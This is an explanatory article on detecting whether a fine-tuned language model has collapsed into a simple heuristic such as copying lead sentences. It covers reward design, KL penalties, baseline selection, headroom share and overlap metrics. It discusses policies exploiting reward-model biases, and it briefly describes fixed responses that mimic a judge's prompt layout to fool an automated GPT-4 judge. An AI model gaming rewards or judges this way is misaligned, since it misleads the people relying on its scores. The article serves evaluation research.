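# Detecting When a Fine-Tuned Model Has Collapsed into a Simple Heuristic

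## What it means for a model to collapse into a simple rule

A language model trained further for one task, such as summarizing news or repairing code, can score well on that task while mostly following a rule that fits in a few lines of a program. In an early, well-documented case from 2019, OpenAI used human ratings to train its GPT-2 model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred the model's summaries by a wide margin to ones people had written, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called such models "smart copiers". According to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters could work quickly by choosing whichever summary copied. The summaries had some value because copied sentences are usually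 true. But someone who saw only the ratings would have thought the model had learned to condense articles, when it had mostly learned to select sentences to copy.

### How training and scoring work

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In its simplest form, developers supply inputs paired with good answers, and each update raises the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model writes several responses to an input, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the first method adjusts single tokens and the second adjusts whole responses. Researchers call the model in training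 a policy, meaning a rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs, and the term applies equally to a model fine-tuned on examples.

The reward may come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human or automatic preferences. In OpenAI's 2019 work, raters picked the best of four candidate summaries, and the reward model learned to score that one highest. A verifiable reward comes instead from a program, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests, which run code and compare its results with the expected ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that this removes the need to train a reward model. It also leaves no reward model to exploit, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives as the motive for the change. Verifiable rewards only work for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

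Many training runs also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues used the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score for output y on input x, π is the policy, ρ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the charge. With β at 0.1, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model costs about 0.23. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores mean something, and it preserves some variety. Some recent models do without it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

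When reference answers exist, developers can score outputs against them, and some have also used those scores as rewards. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, and BLEU, which comes from machine translation, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "storm closes two northern airports", the output "a storm hit two northern towns" contains three of its five words, a single-word recall of 60%, but reports a different event. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's follow-up study, treats ROUGE as a rough proxy for quality. Exact match, common in question answering, is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

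### Three tests for collapse

A heuristic baseline is a simple rule, run on the same task as the policy, that can be written in a few lines and needs little or no understanding of the input. One example is copying the first three sentences of an article, usually called lead-3 (or lead-k for the first k sentences). A policy has collapsed when its outputs, score and failures are mostly those of a heuristic baseline. Collapse is a matter of degree, and its definition contains three tests: the rule scores about as well as the policy, the policy's outputs match the rule's, and the policy fails where the rule fails. A policy that has not collapsed can still meet any one of these tests.

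Suppose a code-repair task consists of 100 functions, of which 80 are already correct and 20 contain a bug. The rule is to return every function unchanged, which passes the unit tests on the 80 correct ones. The 20 buggy functions are the disagreement set, meaning the items on which the rule gives a wrong or poor answer, so following the rule and doing the task produce different outputs. Here are the rule and four invented policies.

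| | Functions that pass | Returned unchanged | Bugs repaired, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-unchanged rule | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Collapsed policy | 80 | 98 | 0 |
| Careless repairer | 80 | 70 | 15 |
| Good repairer | 96 | 84 | 16 |
| Broken model | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The careless repairer gets the same score as the rule because it fixes 15 bugs and breaks 15 working functions. The good repairer has a high agreement rate, which is how often a policy's output matches the baseline's. It returns 84 functions unchanged, but 80 of those needed no change, so most of the agreement reflects competence. The broken model writes garbage for 60 functions, including all the buggy ones, so it fails everywhere the rule fails even though it follows the rule less than half the time. Only the collapsed policy, which adds a harmless comment to two correct functions and returns everything else unchanged, meets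 all three tests. Its wrong answers are also identical to the rule's, which is stronger evidence than failure on the same items.

In practice, too, a model can score about the same as a simple rule without following it. On the news articles of the 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues report an average ROUGE of 31.1 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on example summaries and 31.6 for lead-3. Yet by OpenAI's count, only about 16% of the fine-tuned model's sentences appeared verbatim in the article. The model's problem was inaccuracy, as 11 of the 30 summaries that the researchers checked made statements the article did not support.

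### Why training ends at the rule

A reward function scores an output for a given input, regardless of how the policy produced it. On every training item where the rule produces an acceptable output, following the rule therefore gets the same reward as doing the task. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for the answers to a single prompt. If valid outputs receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, every distribution that puts all its probability on valid outputs reaches the maximum. A policy that always gives the same valid answer gets the same reward as one that gives the full variety of valid answers.

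The argument also applies to rules, except that the rule receives less reward on the disagreement set, so those items push the policy away from it. How large that set must be is an empirical question. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports on agents trained on data where a superficial cue in the prompt tended to accompany the need for a particular tool. The agents learned to choose the tool by the cue, but this shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task dropped below about 80%. That figure comes from controlled synthetic data and should not be used as a general threshold, but it suggests that a modest minority of exceptions in the training data can be enough to prevent the shortcut.

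When the reward comes from a learned model, following a simple rule may score higher than doing the task properly. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and markers of confidence among the surface features that reward models come to favor, and warns that training a policy on such a reward can amplify the bias.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model actually produces, and simple rules are often among them from the start. This partly explains why the policy ends up with the rule rather than another behavior that earns the same reward. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries. OpenAI told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalize copying. Copied summaries were accurate, so raters preferred them, and copying increased. The general idea, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, is that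 training after the initial stage mostly draws out behavior the base model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites similar evidence from reasoning tasks, where base models often match their reinforcement-trained versions when both are allowed many attempts. Lambert expects the theory to hold mainly for lighter training that specializes a model, and less for the compute-heavy training of frontier systems.

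The remaining part is a feedback loop. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized policy that chooses among outcomes with probabilities p. The advantage a of an outcome is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, two outcomes i and j drift apart at the rate

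d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

A policy might follow the rule on 30% of its attempts, do the task properly on 10% and fail on the remaining 60%, with a reward of 1 for either kind of success. The average reward is 0.4, so both successes have an advantage of 0.6. The push toward each is its frequency times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the rule and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the proper method. The rule starts out three times as common, and its lead grows even though both successes earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues regard the eventual collapse as unavoidable under this objective. When the rewards are equal, the advantages shrink as failures become rare, so the lead grows more slowly over time and most of the growth happens early in training.

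Sampling adds to the effect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out that as one way of solving a problem becomes rare, both its chance of being sampled and its expected contribution to the update approach zero. They drew 16 responses per prompt. A method with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of groups that size, so it gets no reward in them.

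*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several distinct formats, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The models settled on one format within the first pass through the training questions. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and ended with the rarer, more accurate format. After the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, a model with similar starting shares settled on that format instead and finished less accurate. A format's starting share therefore affects the outcome but does not determine it alone. In an extreme case from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on a single problem that rewarded bare answers cut the average response from about 511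 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, and accuracy on several reasoning benchmarks fell afterwards.

The KL penalty slows this process without reversing it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that at the optimum of the penalized objective, two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the starting model, so a rule that was three times as likely as the proper method stays three times as likely. When rewards differ, the ratio changes by a factor of e^((rᵢ − rⱼ)/β). With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news, a half-point lead in the reward model's score multiplies the ratio by about 148. A stronger penalty helps preserve alternatives. When Zhao and colleagues raised β tenfold, some natural-language solutions survived alongside the dominant code format, at about the same accuracy.

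This does not mean that reinforcement learning normally causes collapse. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had two reasoning patterns available and were trained on mixtures of two kinds of problem. Whether the mixture was even or 90 to 10, the models reached near-perfect accuracy, and the share of each pattern in their outputs tracked the share of problems it suited. The models were matching the pattern to the problem, even when one pattern seemed to be taking over. They could learn to do this because using a pattern on problems it did not suit lowered the reward.

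### Failures that resemble collapse

Mode collapse is a loss of variety among the outputs for the same input, whereas collapse into a heuristic concerns how outputs depend on inputs. For example, a policy that always returns the same valid coloring of a given graph has lost variety, but it still colors every graph correctly. d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety as the probability that two correct answers to one problem are different solutions, 1 − Σq², where each q is one solution's share of the correct answers. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a single solution gives 0. On the easier levels of their benchmark, leading commercial models answered 99% of questions correctly but averaged only 0.23 on this measure, while a model with under two billion parameters answered 27% correctly and scored 0.57.

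A collapsed policy can still produce varied wording. If a summarizer always rephrases an article's first three sentences, ten samples may be worded ten different ways but all have the same lead-3 content. D'Aliberti and colleagues caution that measures that compare tokens can count rewording as a new solution, so they would rate this policy as varied.

A model can also score high because it has memorized the test data. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists benchmark contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, separately from mode collapse among the causes of failures that training metrics miss. A policy that has memorized the answers gets them right even on the disagreement set, where a rule gives wrong answers. On new items of the same kind, the memorizing policy's score drops, while the rule-following policy's score stays the same because the rule applies to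 new inputs too.

Finally, a policy may simply have broken. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a coding task so hard that almost no attempt earned a reward. Within 30 steps the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, though the task required multi-line edits. Engineers call this collapse too, and the behavior was simple, but it earned almost no reward, so the policy had not found a simple rule that kept its score up. The failure was visible from the reward curve alone.

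## Choosing the simple baselines

All three tests for collapse compare the policy with a rule, which the investigator has to write first, preferably before looking at the policy's test outputs. An investigator who has already seen the outputs can keep adding conditions until some rule fits them, or can stop at a weak rule that the policy beats comfortably. The investigator starts by listing the candidate rules with a one-line reason for each, writes them as programs, and sets any adjustable number, such as the k in lead-k, on development data (labelled items in neither the training set nor the test set). The investigator then freezes the programs and runs them on the test set before opening the policy's results.

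Researchers can still add a rule they think of later, but they need to test it on new items and record when they added it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) sets a good example in an appendix, which describes its simple baselines as "computed after the outputs existed".

### Finding candidate rules

The labelling instructions are a good place to start. OpenAI's 2019 instructions had no rule against copying, so a careful reader could have listed "copy sentences" as a baseline before training began. It also helps to label about twenty items by hand, at the speed expected of raters, to see which checks are quick, as spotting copied sentences was for OpenAI's raters.

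If the reward is a program, evaluators can read its code and then test it on junk outputs, such as an empty output, a copy of the prompt, one fixed sentence, the correct answer to a different item, or the same paragraph repeated ten times. Any of these that earns a substantial reward is a candidate baseline.

A reward model has no readable rules, so the investigator has to measure what it rewards. The investigator can draw several outputs per prompt from the starting model, score them, and correlate the scores with simple quantities such as length, the content's position in the source document, and the share of output words that also occur in the input. These correlations are best computed among outputs for the same prompt, because some questions need longer answers than others. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between reward and length of 0.72 for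 web question answering, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue.

Checking only the human labels can understate the problem. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that length alone predicts the preferred answer about 59% of the time in WebGPT, a web question-answering dataset, 61% in a set of assistant dialogues and 67% in a set of Reddit answers, where chance would be 50%. The 0.72 correlation also comes from WebGPT. It is on a different scale from the 59% figure, but Singhal and colleagues likewise found only a slight tilt toward longer answers in the preference data and traced most of the length bias to the reward models.

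The last step is to read the fifty highest-scoring samples beside fifty from the middle of the range and write down any difference that someone who doesn't know the subject would notice. These samples come from the starting model, so reading them doesn't compromise the later comparison with the policy.

### The baselines, from weakest to strongest

The order below is approximate and varies by task. For instance, returning the input unchanged may beat almost everything else on a code-repair set where most functions already work.

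| Baseline | Explanation of the score that a clear win rules out |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the options | Luck |
| Constant or most common answer | Some answers are correct more often than others |
| Random k sentences of the document | Any text of that length from the document would do |
| Lead-k | Position in the document is enough |
| Unchanged input | The input already contains most of what the metric rewards |
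| Longest of n samples from the starting model | Extra length earns the score |
| Random answer from the training set | The usual format and phrasing are enough |
| Answer to the nearest training example | Looking up a similar item is enough |
| Small classifier on surface features | Length, word counts or overlap give the answer away |
| Starting model with a good prompt | Fine-tuning added only what a prompt can supply |

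Even a baseline that always gives the same answer needs to be chosen with care. *MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about images and text, includes two simple baselines: random choice scores 23.6%, and always picking the most frequent choice scores 26.6%. One model with 11 billion parameters scored 23.9%, slightly better than chance but worse than giving the same answer every time. A task can also have more than one constant baseline. On one task in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, always picking the same option letter is right at most 51% of the time because the order of the options changes from question to question, while always picking the same answer text is right 82% of the time. A model with 80% accuracy would look impressive if it were compared only with the first baseline, even though it does worse than the second.

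A baseline of randomly chosen sentences shows how high a summary can score without any deliberate selection. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports ROUGE scores on a standard set of news articles of 40.1 for lead-3 and 29.6 for random sentences of the same average length. Random selection therefore achieved nearly three quarters of lead-3's score.

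The longest-of-n baseline tests whether a policy improved only by writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model, kept the longest, and had a panel of model judges compare it with an ordinary answer from the same model. They ran the same comparison for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Task | Average tokens: longest of 8 | Average tokens: policy | Win rate: longest of 8 | Win rate: policy |
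|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 249 | 257 | 57% | 58% |
| Web question answering | 141 | 230 | 48% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 117 | 94 | 52% | 63% |

On technical questions, picking the longest answer did about as well as training. On dialogue it did much worse, even though its answers were longer than the policy's, so picking long answers does not explain the policy's gain there. The web result is less informative because the longest of eight answers was still far shorter than the policy's typical answer. Sampling more than eight answers would have made the test fairer.

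The small classifier helps when nobody can think of a rule. A logistic regression on length, punctuation and common words takes minutes to train, and an investigator can often turn its largest weights into a rule of one or two lines.

Most tasks also have their own simple strategies that no general list contains. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) has language models play a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and it uses two baselines. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Tit-for-tat earned 1.782 points per round and grim trigger earned 1.811. Only two of the tested models beat both, with 1.836 and 1.867.

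### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

If the baseline is too weak, a collapsed policy looks skilled. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from automated search for game-playing methods. A candidate could beat an opponent that moves at random just by capturing a piece whenever possible, so the system excludes games against that opponent from the measure it uses to select candidates.

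Weak baselines are common in published research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved differential equations faster than standard numerical methods, 60 of which understated the standard methods' performance. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write a reasonable baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that had introduced deep-learning methods. Each attempt was a single script with a 30-minute limit. The typical baseline recovered 95.5% of the published model's advantage over a trivial predictor (a constant or a fixed rule with nothing fitted to data). On 12 of the 36 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model. The language model could often read the published score in the task's documentation,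 and none of the tasks involved generating text, so the figures may not carry over to summarization or code. Still, asking a language model for baselines is an easy way to extend the list, provided it has not seen the policy's outputs.

A baseline that is too strong causes the opposite error, because a policy can match it while doing the task properly. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score in that study, 47 used a neural-network library. Those programs are more complex than a rule of a few lines, even if they are simple by the standards of the field, so matching one doesn't indicate collapse. A policy that only matches the starting model with a good prompt has gained little from fine-tuning, but it hasn't necessarily fallen back on a heuristic, because the starting model can use the meaning of its input.

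Whether a baseline is too weak or too strong can depend on the metric. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) includes a baseline that finds the most similar correct program among training solutions to the same exercise. Because that program is already correct, it passes every test, and no policy could beat the baseline on correctness. But its answers needed 37.5 character edits on average, against about 11 for the students' own repairs, so it is a weak baseline for small, readable fixes.

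### Rules of fair comparison

Length is the first thing to control, because it changes scores by itself. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, random sentences scored 24.5 at an average of 43 words and 29.6 at 85 words. TextRank, which picks the most central sentences, scored 34.5 with a 50-word limit and 36.3 with a 70-word limit, but the shorter version beat random text of the same length by 33% and the longer one by only 26%. The baseline should therefore have the same length limit as the policy, the same method of cutting off text that exceeds it, and a similar average length.

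The evaluator should tune numbers such as k on the development data. If the policy usually writes two sentences, lead-3 may score poorly only because it is too long. Compound rules are also acceptable. On emails, lead-3 would include a greeting such as "Hi all, hope you're well", whereas "skip the greeting, then take three sentences" might come close to the policy. The rule should still fit in a few lines, and each added condition should improve the score on development data. Trying forty variants on the test set and reporting the best one overstates the baseline's performance.

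Comparisons with the starting model go wrong in more ways, since its score depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token), the output limit and the program that extracts the answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends tuning the sampling settings separately for each model, setting the output limit high enough for complete answers, and repeating small tests with at least ten random seeds. One of the paper's tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

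A small model called Open-RS3 shows how much these details matter. Its developers reported 46.7% on that test. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.9%, averaged over 32 single attempts per problem under standard settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 29.7% for Open-RS3 and 28.7% for the model it started from, each with a standard deviation of nearly five points. Some gains remain under careful evaluation. In the same study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised another model from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

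Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular reinforcement learning papers in 2025 and found that most reported scores for the starting model well below those from official releases or standardized tests. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, found that training with random rewards raised a model's score on those 500 problems by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points. But the reviewers compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models, so better settings might have raised the trained model's score as well.

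The policy and the baseline must also get the same number of attempts. If the policy gets credit when any of 16 attempts succeeds, the baseline needs 16 attempts too. A fixed rule gives the same output every time, so it should be compared with a single attempt by the policy.

### Why the judges must score the baseline too

People or models that judge the policy's outputs should also judge the baseline's, mixed in at random and without labels. A 58% win rate on technical questions is weak evidence of better quality if the same judges give 57% to a baseline that picks the longest of eight ordinary answers.

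Scoring baselines with a model judge also tests the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed responses, each submitted unchanged for all 805 instructions of a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4. Responses that praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. A response that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt confused the judge and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%, or 86.5% after an automated search for a better prefix. The best verified model on the leaderboard had 57.5%. An ordinary constant answer is therefore a useful check, but a low score for it doesn't show that the judge is reliable, particularly when a policy has trained against that judge and may have found such a weakness. Tu and colleagues also recommend scoring the same outputs under several versions of the judge's prompt and reporting the spread. If the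 spread is wider than the gap between policy and baseline, the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

### The headroom share

A raw gain over the baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how large a gain was possible. The headroom share puts the policy's score P on a scale where the baseline's score B is 0 and the oracle's score O is 1. The policy has gained P − B out of a possible O − B, so the share is

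H = (P − B) / (O − B)

Converting the metric from fractions to percentages, or adding a constant to every score, leaves H unchanged. A negative value means the policy scores below the rule. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented task | Baseline | Policy | Oracle | Raw gain | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (ROUGE) | 40 | 43 | 46 | 3 | 50% |
| Questions about documents (exact match) | 30 | 42 | 90 | 12 | 20% |
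| Support emails (ROUGE) | 44 | 45 | 46 | 1 | 50% |

The news policy gains only 3 points, but that is half of the available headroom. The question-answering policy gains 12 points and still leaves 80% of its headroom unused. The email policy also gains half of its headroom, but the evidence is much weaker because a one-point error in its score would move that share to 0% or 100%. Resampling the test items with replacement a thousand times, and recomputing all three scores each time, shows how uncertain a share is. An evaluation should report the range that covers 95% of the resulting shares, along with the raw scores.

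The share also depends on the kind of oracle. For the news summaries, 46 might be the best score reachable by copying whole sentences. If the oracle were instead a perfect ROUGE score of 100, the same policy's share would be 5%, but only a summary that reproduced the reference would score 100. A policy that writes its own sentences can beat the best copied summary and get a share above 100%, and then a different oracle is needed. When no exact oracle exists, one substitute is a copy of the model trained directly on the test items. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning benchmarks in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* and found almost no advantage over ordinary training, so those benchmarks had little headroom left to measure.

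A share near zero meets only the first test for collapse. In the earlier code-repair example, if the oracle is a perfect score of 100, the careless repairer has a share of 0% and the good repairer has 80%, but neither has collapsed.

Ellington and colleagues use a related ratio, (B − T) / (P − T), where T is the score of the trivial predictor. It is the fraction of the policy's advantage over the trivial predictor that the simple baseline also achieves. If random sentences scored 30 on the invented news task, the ratio would be 10/13, or 77%. Ellington and colleagues caution that the value depends on the choice of trivial predictor, and that equal steps on the scale need not be equally useful. Both cautions also apply to the headroom share.

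### When the rule beats the oracle or the human reference

An oracle that may copy any three sentences can always choose the first three, so it cannot score below lead-3 on the same metric. If it does, the most likely cause is a mistake, such as different length limits or a search that missed the best combination. The headroom formula can still give a plausible result in this case. If lead-3 scores 50, the oracle 45 and the policy 48, the headroom share is 40%, even though the policy is worse than lead-3.

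If there is no mistake, the oracle's outputs were usually selected with one metric and scored with another. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of 60 articles for informativeness on a scale from 1 to 7. Lead-3 averaged 3.36, while an oracle made of the passages that best matched the reference averaged 2.96. The oracle's summaries were much shorter, at 31 words against 79, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, overlap with the reference was not a reliable substitute for these people's judgments, so a headroom share based on overlap would not have measured informativeness.

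A rule that beats the human-written reference is a similar warning. The metric may reward something irrelevant, or the reference may be poor. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people often prefer model-written summaries to the human references in standard datasets. To find out which is at fault, evaluators can have careful readers compare the rule's output with the reference on about fifty items, with the source text and plenty of time. The metric needs replacing if they prefer the reference, and the references need replacing if they prefer the rule's output. Until then, a higher score on that metric is not evidence that a policy does the task better.

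## Measuring how closely outputs follow a baseline

The second test for collapse compares the policy's outputs with the rule's, item by item. The right measure depends on the type of output. Exact matching works for multiple-choice answers, but it would miss a summary that closely follows an article's opening without repeating any of its sentences.

### Exact agreement and sentence overlap

For labels, short answers and code, the agreement rate A is the share of n test items on which the policy's output y equals the baseline's output h(x):

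A = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = h(xᵢ)]

The term in brackets is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Before comparing outputs, the investigator removes differences that don't matter, such as capitalization in answers or comments in code. In the earlier code-repair example, ignoring comments would raise the collapsed policy's agreement from 98 functions to 100.

If the policy samples its outputs, averaging over several samples per item estimates the probability it gives to the baseline's output. Two samples from the same policy will also differ on some items. If two samples match each other 80% of the time and match the baseline 78% of the time, the policy's outputs agree with the baseline about as often as they agree with each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, in which comparing two samples from one model should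 show no effect.

For summaries made of whole source sentences, measuring overlap is more informative than checking for an exact match. If S is the set of sentences the policy selected and L is the set the baseline selected, the overlap is |S ∩ L| / |S|. A three-sentence summary that takes two sentences from the lead has an overlap of 67%.

### Copy rate and novel word sequences

The simplest copy rate is the share of output sentences that appear verbatim in the input. It misses a policy that copies twenty words and changes the twenty-first. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, solve this by working through the summary from left to right and marking, at each point, the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. If |S| now stands for the number of words in the summary and |f| for the number in a copied run f, then

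coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

A ten-word summary that copies one run of three words and another of four from its source has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. If the seven copied words form a single run, coverage stays at 0.7 but density rises to 4.9. Density is the better sign of copying because any summary shares many single words with its source.

The share of novel word sequences measures how far an output departs from its input. It is the percentage of the output's n-word sequences, usually with n set to 3, that do not occur in the input. It needs to be compared with the share in human-written references. *Multi-News* (2019) reports that 74% of the three-word sequences in the reference summaries of CNN/Daily Mail, a standard set of news articles, do not occur in the articles. *StructSum* (2020) reports 6% for an older summarizer with a built-in copying mechanism.

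### The histogram of source positions

Unlike a copy rate, a histogram of source positions shows which part of the document the content came from and detects a policy that rephrases the opening sentences. To build it, the investigator matches each output sentence to the source sentence it most likely came from, divides every document into K segments of equal length, and calculates the share of matches in each segment.

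Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide the source into ten segments and match each summary sentence to a single source sentence. They compare how often each word appears in the two sentences, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, allow several source sentences per summary sentence, which suits summaries that merge sentences. At each step they add the source sentence that most increases single-word ROUGE, stopping when none increases it. In its main analysis, *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) locates the summary's two-word sequences in the source instead of matching sentences.

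All three methods can go wrong when an article repeats itself, as news articles often do, because content taken from the twelfth paragraph may match the first equally well. Labelling about fifty output sentences by hand shows how often this happens. In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (2024), human annotators traced summaries back to their source sentences. These clustered near the beginning of the document but also spread over the rest of it, so some concentration at the start is normal.

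The policy's histogram needs to be compared with both the rule's and the human references'. Chhabra and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much content would have to move, and how far, to turn one histogram into the other. If F and G are the cumulative shares of two histograms, the distance as a fraction of document length is

W = (1/K) Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

Suppose a policy draws 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of its content from four equal, successive segments, and the references draw 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The distance between them is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.14. A rule that takes everything from the first segment is about 0.11 away from the policy, so the policy's content is slightly closer in position to the rule's than to the references'.

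Chhabra and colleagues found that the language models they tested stayed close to the references on three of four datasets. The exception was XSum, where the references draw evenly on the whole article but the models favored the beginning. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* instead reports that models favored the beginning more than the references did on every dataset. The studies used different matching methods and data, so an investigator should check that a result holds under at least two matching methods. More recently, Elaraby and Litman found that eight open models drew mostly on the beginning and end of long legal opinions, while the references followed no fixed pattern. A lead baseline would capture only the models' use of the beginning.

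### Surface features and surrogate models

Some policies choose among candidates, such as answer options or retrieved documents. The investigator can then rank the candidates by a surface feature and by the policy's preference, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. If a policy ranks the first five sentences of an article 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, its correlation with position is 0.9. If the oracle ranks them 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, its correlation is 0.6, so much of the policy's preference for early sentences is justified.

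A missing correlation is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter if the feature hardly varies. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of stories, where one story in each pair came from a reasoning model. Readers tended to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than the other story's, with a correlation of −0.59. The pairs from DeepSeek models showed no such correlation, but their sentence lengths barely differed.

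Option order is a common feature to check, particularly in smaller models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an answer's position strongly affects models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that larger size and longer reasoning greatly reduce the effect.

A surrogate model is a small program, such as a logistic regression or a shallow decision tree, that predicts the policy's output using only a combination of surface features. It can be the same program as the small-classifier baseline, but the investigator trains it on the policy's outputs instead of the correct answers, as *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) recommends. Its fidelity is how often it agrees with the policy on items it was not trained on.

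The investigator should compare the surrogate's fidelity with two baselines. The first is the fidelity of always predicting the policy's most common answer, which is 80% if the policy answers "yes" on 80% of items. The second is the accuracy of the same surrogate when trained on the reference answers. If it predicts those equally well, the features may just be good guides to the correct answer.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression to study how language models choose between two numbers, names or invented cities when neither choice is correct. Each dataset contained 200 pairs, presented in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons. The models chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of pairs. As a control, the researchers generated choices from random preference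 orders. One of these orders favored the larger number in only 41% of pairs, and even that result was statistically significant. Running the same analysis on random choices shows how large an effect can arise by chance.

Overlapping features make it hard to identify the rule that outputs follow. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French users' votes between chatbot answers, the estimated effect of bold text fell from 20% to 11% once the analysis included length and language. All the features together predicted only 64% of votes, even on the data used to fit the model.

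Even when fidelity is high, the policy may reach its answers differently from the surrogate. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, meaning matching predictions, from matching decision processes. Collapse is defined by outputs, scores and failures, so external fidelity is the relevant kind here. It holds only for inputs like the ones tested, so two systems that agree on ordinary articles may disagree on unusual ones.

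### Why raw agreement misleads

Every competent policy often agrees with a rule that is often right. In a hypothetical example, two policies each choose one extract per article from 1,000 news articles, and the lead is the best extract in 600 of them.

| | Takes the lead when it is best (600 articles) | Takes the lead when it is not best (400 articles) | Overall agreement with the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
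| Policy A | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| Policy B | 95% | 15% | 63% |
| Oracle | 100% | 0% | 60% |

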